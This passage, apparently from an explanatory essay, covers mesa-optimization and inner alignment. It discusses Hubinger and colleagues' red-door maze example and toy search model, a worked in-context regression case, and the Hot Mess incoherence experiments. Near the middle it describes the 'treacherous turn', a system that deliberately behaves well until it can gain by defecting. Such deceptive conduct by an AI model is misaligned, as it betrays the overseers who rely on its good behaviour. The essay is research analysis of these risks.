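If we include training in the system, the target is a set of weights with low loss, and the forward pass is one component. Flint discusses a similar case, in which a person working to make money and the economy around them can form an optimizing system. The person needs a liver to keep going, but Flint thinks there is no answer to whether the liver is an optimizer. There may also be no answer to whether layer 20 of a network is an optimizer.

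The reviewer of Flint's essay objects that his definition is too broad for thinking about risks from AI. Under that definition, a pandemic optimizes for infection and runaway warming optimizes for temperature. The reviewer thinks an agent must also learn, meaning that it can steer towards an outcome in many environments without knowing in advance which one it is in.

In-context gradient descent has a limited form of this ability, because the network has to find the rule from the prompt. But the network only predicts a number and doesn't steer anything.

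### What follows for inner alignment?

Hubinger and colleagues use "inner alignment" for the problem of making a mesa-optimizer's objective match the base objective. Training selects a model by its outputs, so the two objectives can agree on all the training data and differ elsewhere. They imagine a system trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to seek red things, and we would find out only when a maze had a blue door.

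The in-context learner gives a harmless example. Its inner objective is to fit the prompt with a straight line through the origin, while the base objective is to predict the query's value. The two agree as long as all the problems are linear. The examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), however, fit both y = 2x and y = 2ˣ. If the true function is 2ˣ, the right answer at x = 3 is 8, but the network would still approach 6, with an inner loss close to zero. The result is only a wrong number, whereas Hubinger and colleagues worry particularly about an optimizer whose objective and procedure generalize to the real world.

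They also offer a simple model of when training should produce internal search. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Suppose training can supply P bits in total, the environment has N situations that each need a different policy, and building a model that can do x bits of search costs f(x) of the P bits. Each situation then receives

(P − f(x))/N + x

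bits. If P is 1,000 and f(x) is 20x, then with 10 situations it is best not to search at all, which gives each situation 100 bits. With 100 situations, tuning alone gives each of them only 10 bits, while a model that does 50 bits of search gives each of them 50. Varied tasks therefore favour search.

Hubinger and colleagues note that a model's limited computation caps x, the bits of search it can do, and a fixed number of layers limits computation in this way. If one pass allows only 5 bits of search, the total with 100 situations rises from 10 to just 14. They expect that a penalty on computing time would discourage search, while the ability to store and reuse intermediate results would encourage it. By this reasoning, learned search is more likely in looped models and models that read back their own written steps than in a single pass through a standard network. They describe the formula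 as only a toy model.

Building an optimizer into the architecture, as a test-time training layer does, might reduce the benefit of learning another. It can also let designers specify the objective or train it directly, but Hubinger and colleagues warn that a learned objective may still be wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

They are less sure about the role of search than their definition suggests. They assume that search gives a system a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. Demski thinks that a controller with no internal search might still be severely misaligned, although not by planning a "treacherous turn", in which a system deliberately behaves well until it can gain by doing otherwise. He adds that mesa-optimizers aren't understood well enough to say this with confidence. If he is right, showing that a network doesn't search would rule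 out only some kinds of failure.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) argue that language models before reinforcement learning are dynamical systems but not optimizers, and that training has to make them act as optimizers. To test whether models fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal, they sampled many answers to the same questions and divided the errors into bias, which is consistent, and variance, which is not. They call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence".

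The share of error due to variance, called incoherence, rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were less incoherent on easy questions but showed a noisy trend towards more incoherence on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues also trained transformers to write out the steps of an optimizer descending a badly conditioned quadratic. The errors became more incoherent over more steps, and variance came to dominate as the models grew. They expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

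These experiments measure outputs over many forward passes, so they don't show whether the layers within one pass optimize anything. Also, error-incoherence is the proportion of error due to variance, so it can rise when only the bias falls. If a small model has an error of 0.10, of which 0.02 is variance, its incoherence is 20%. A larger model with an error of 0.04 and the same variance has an incoherence of 50%, even though its answers are no less consistent.
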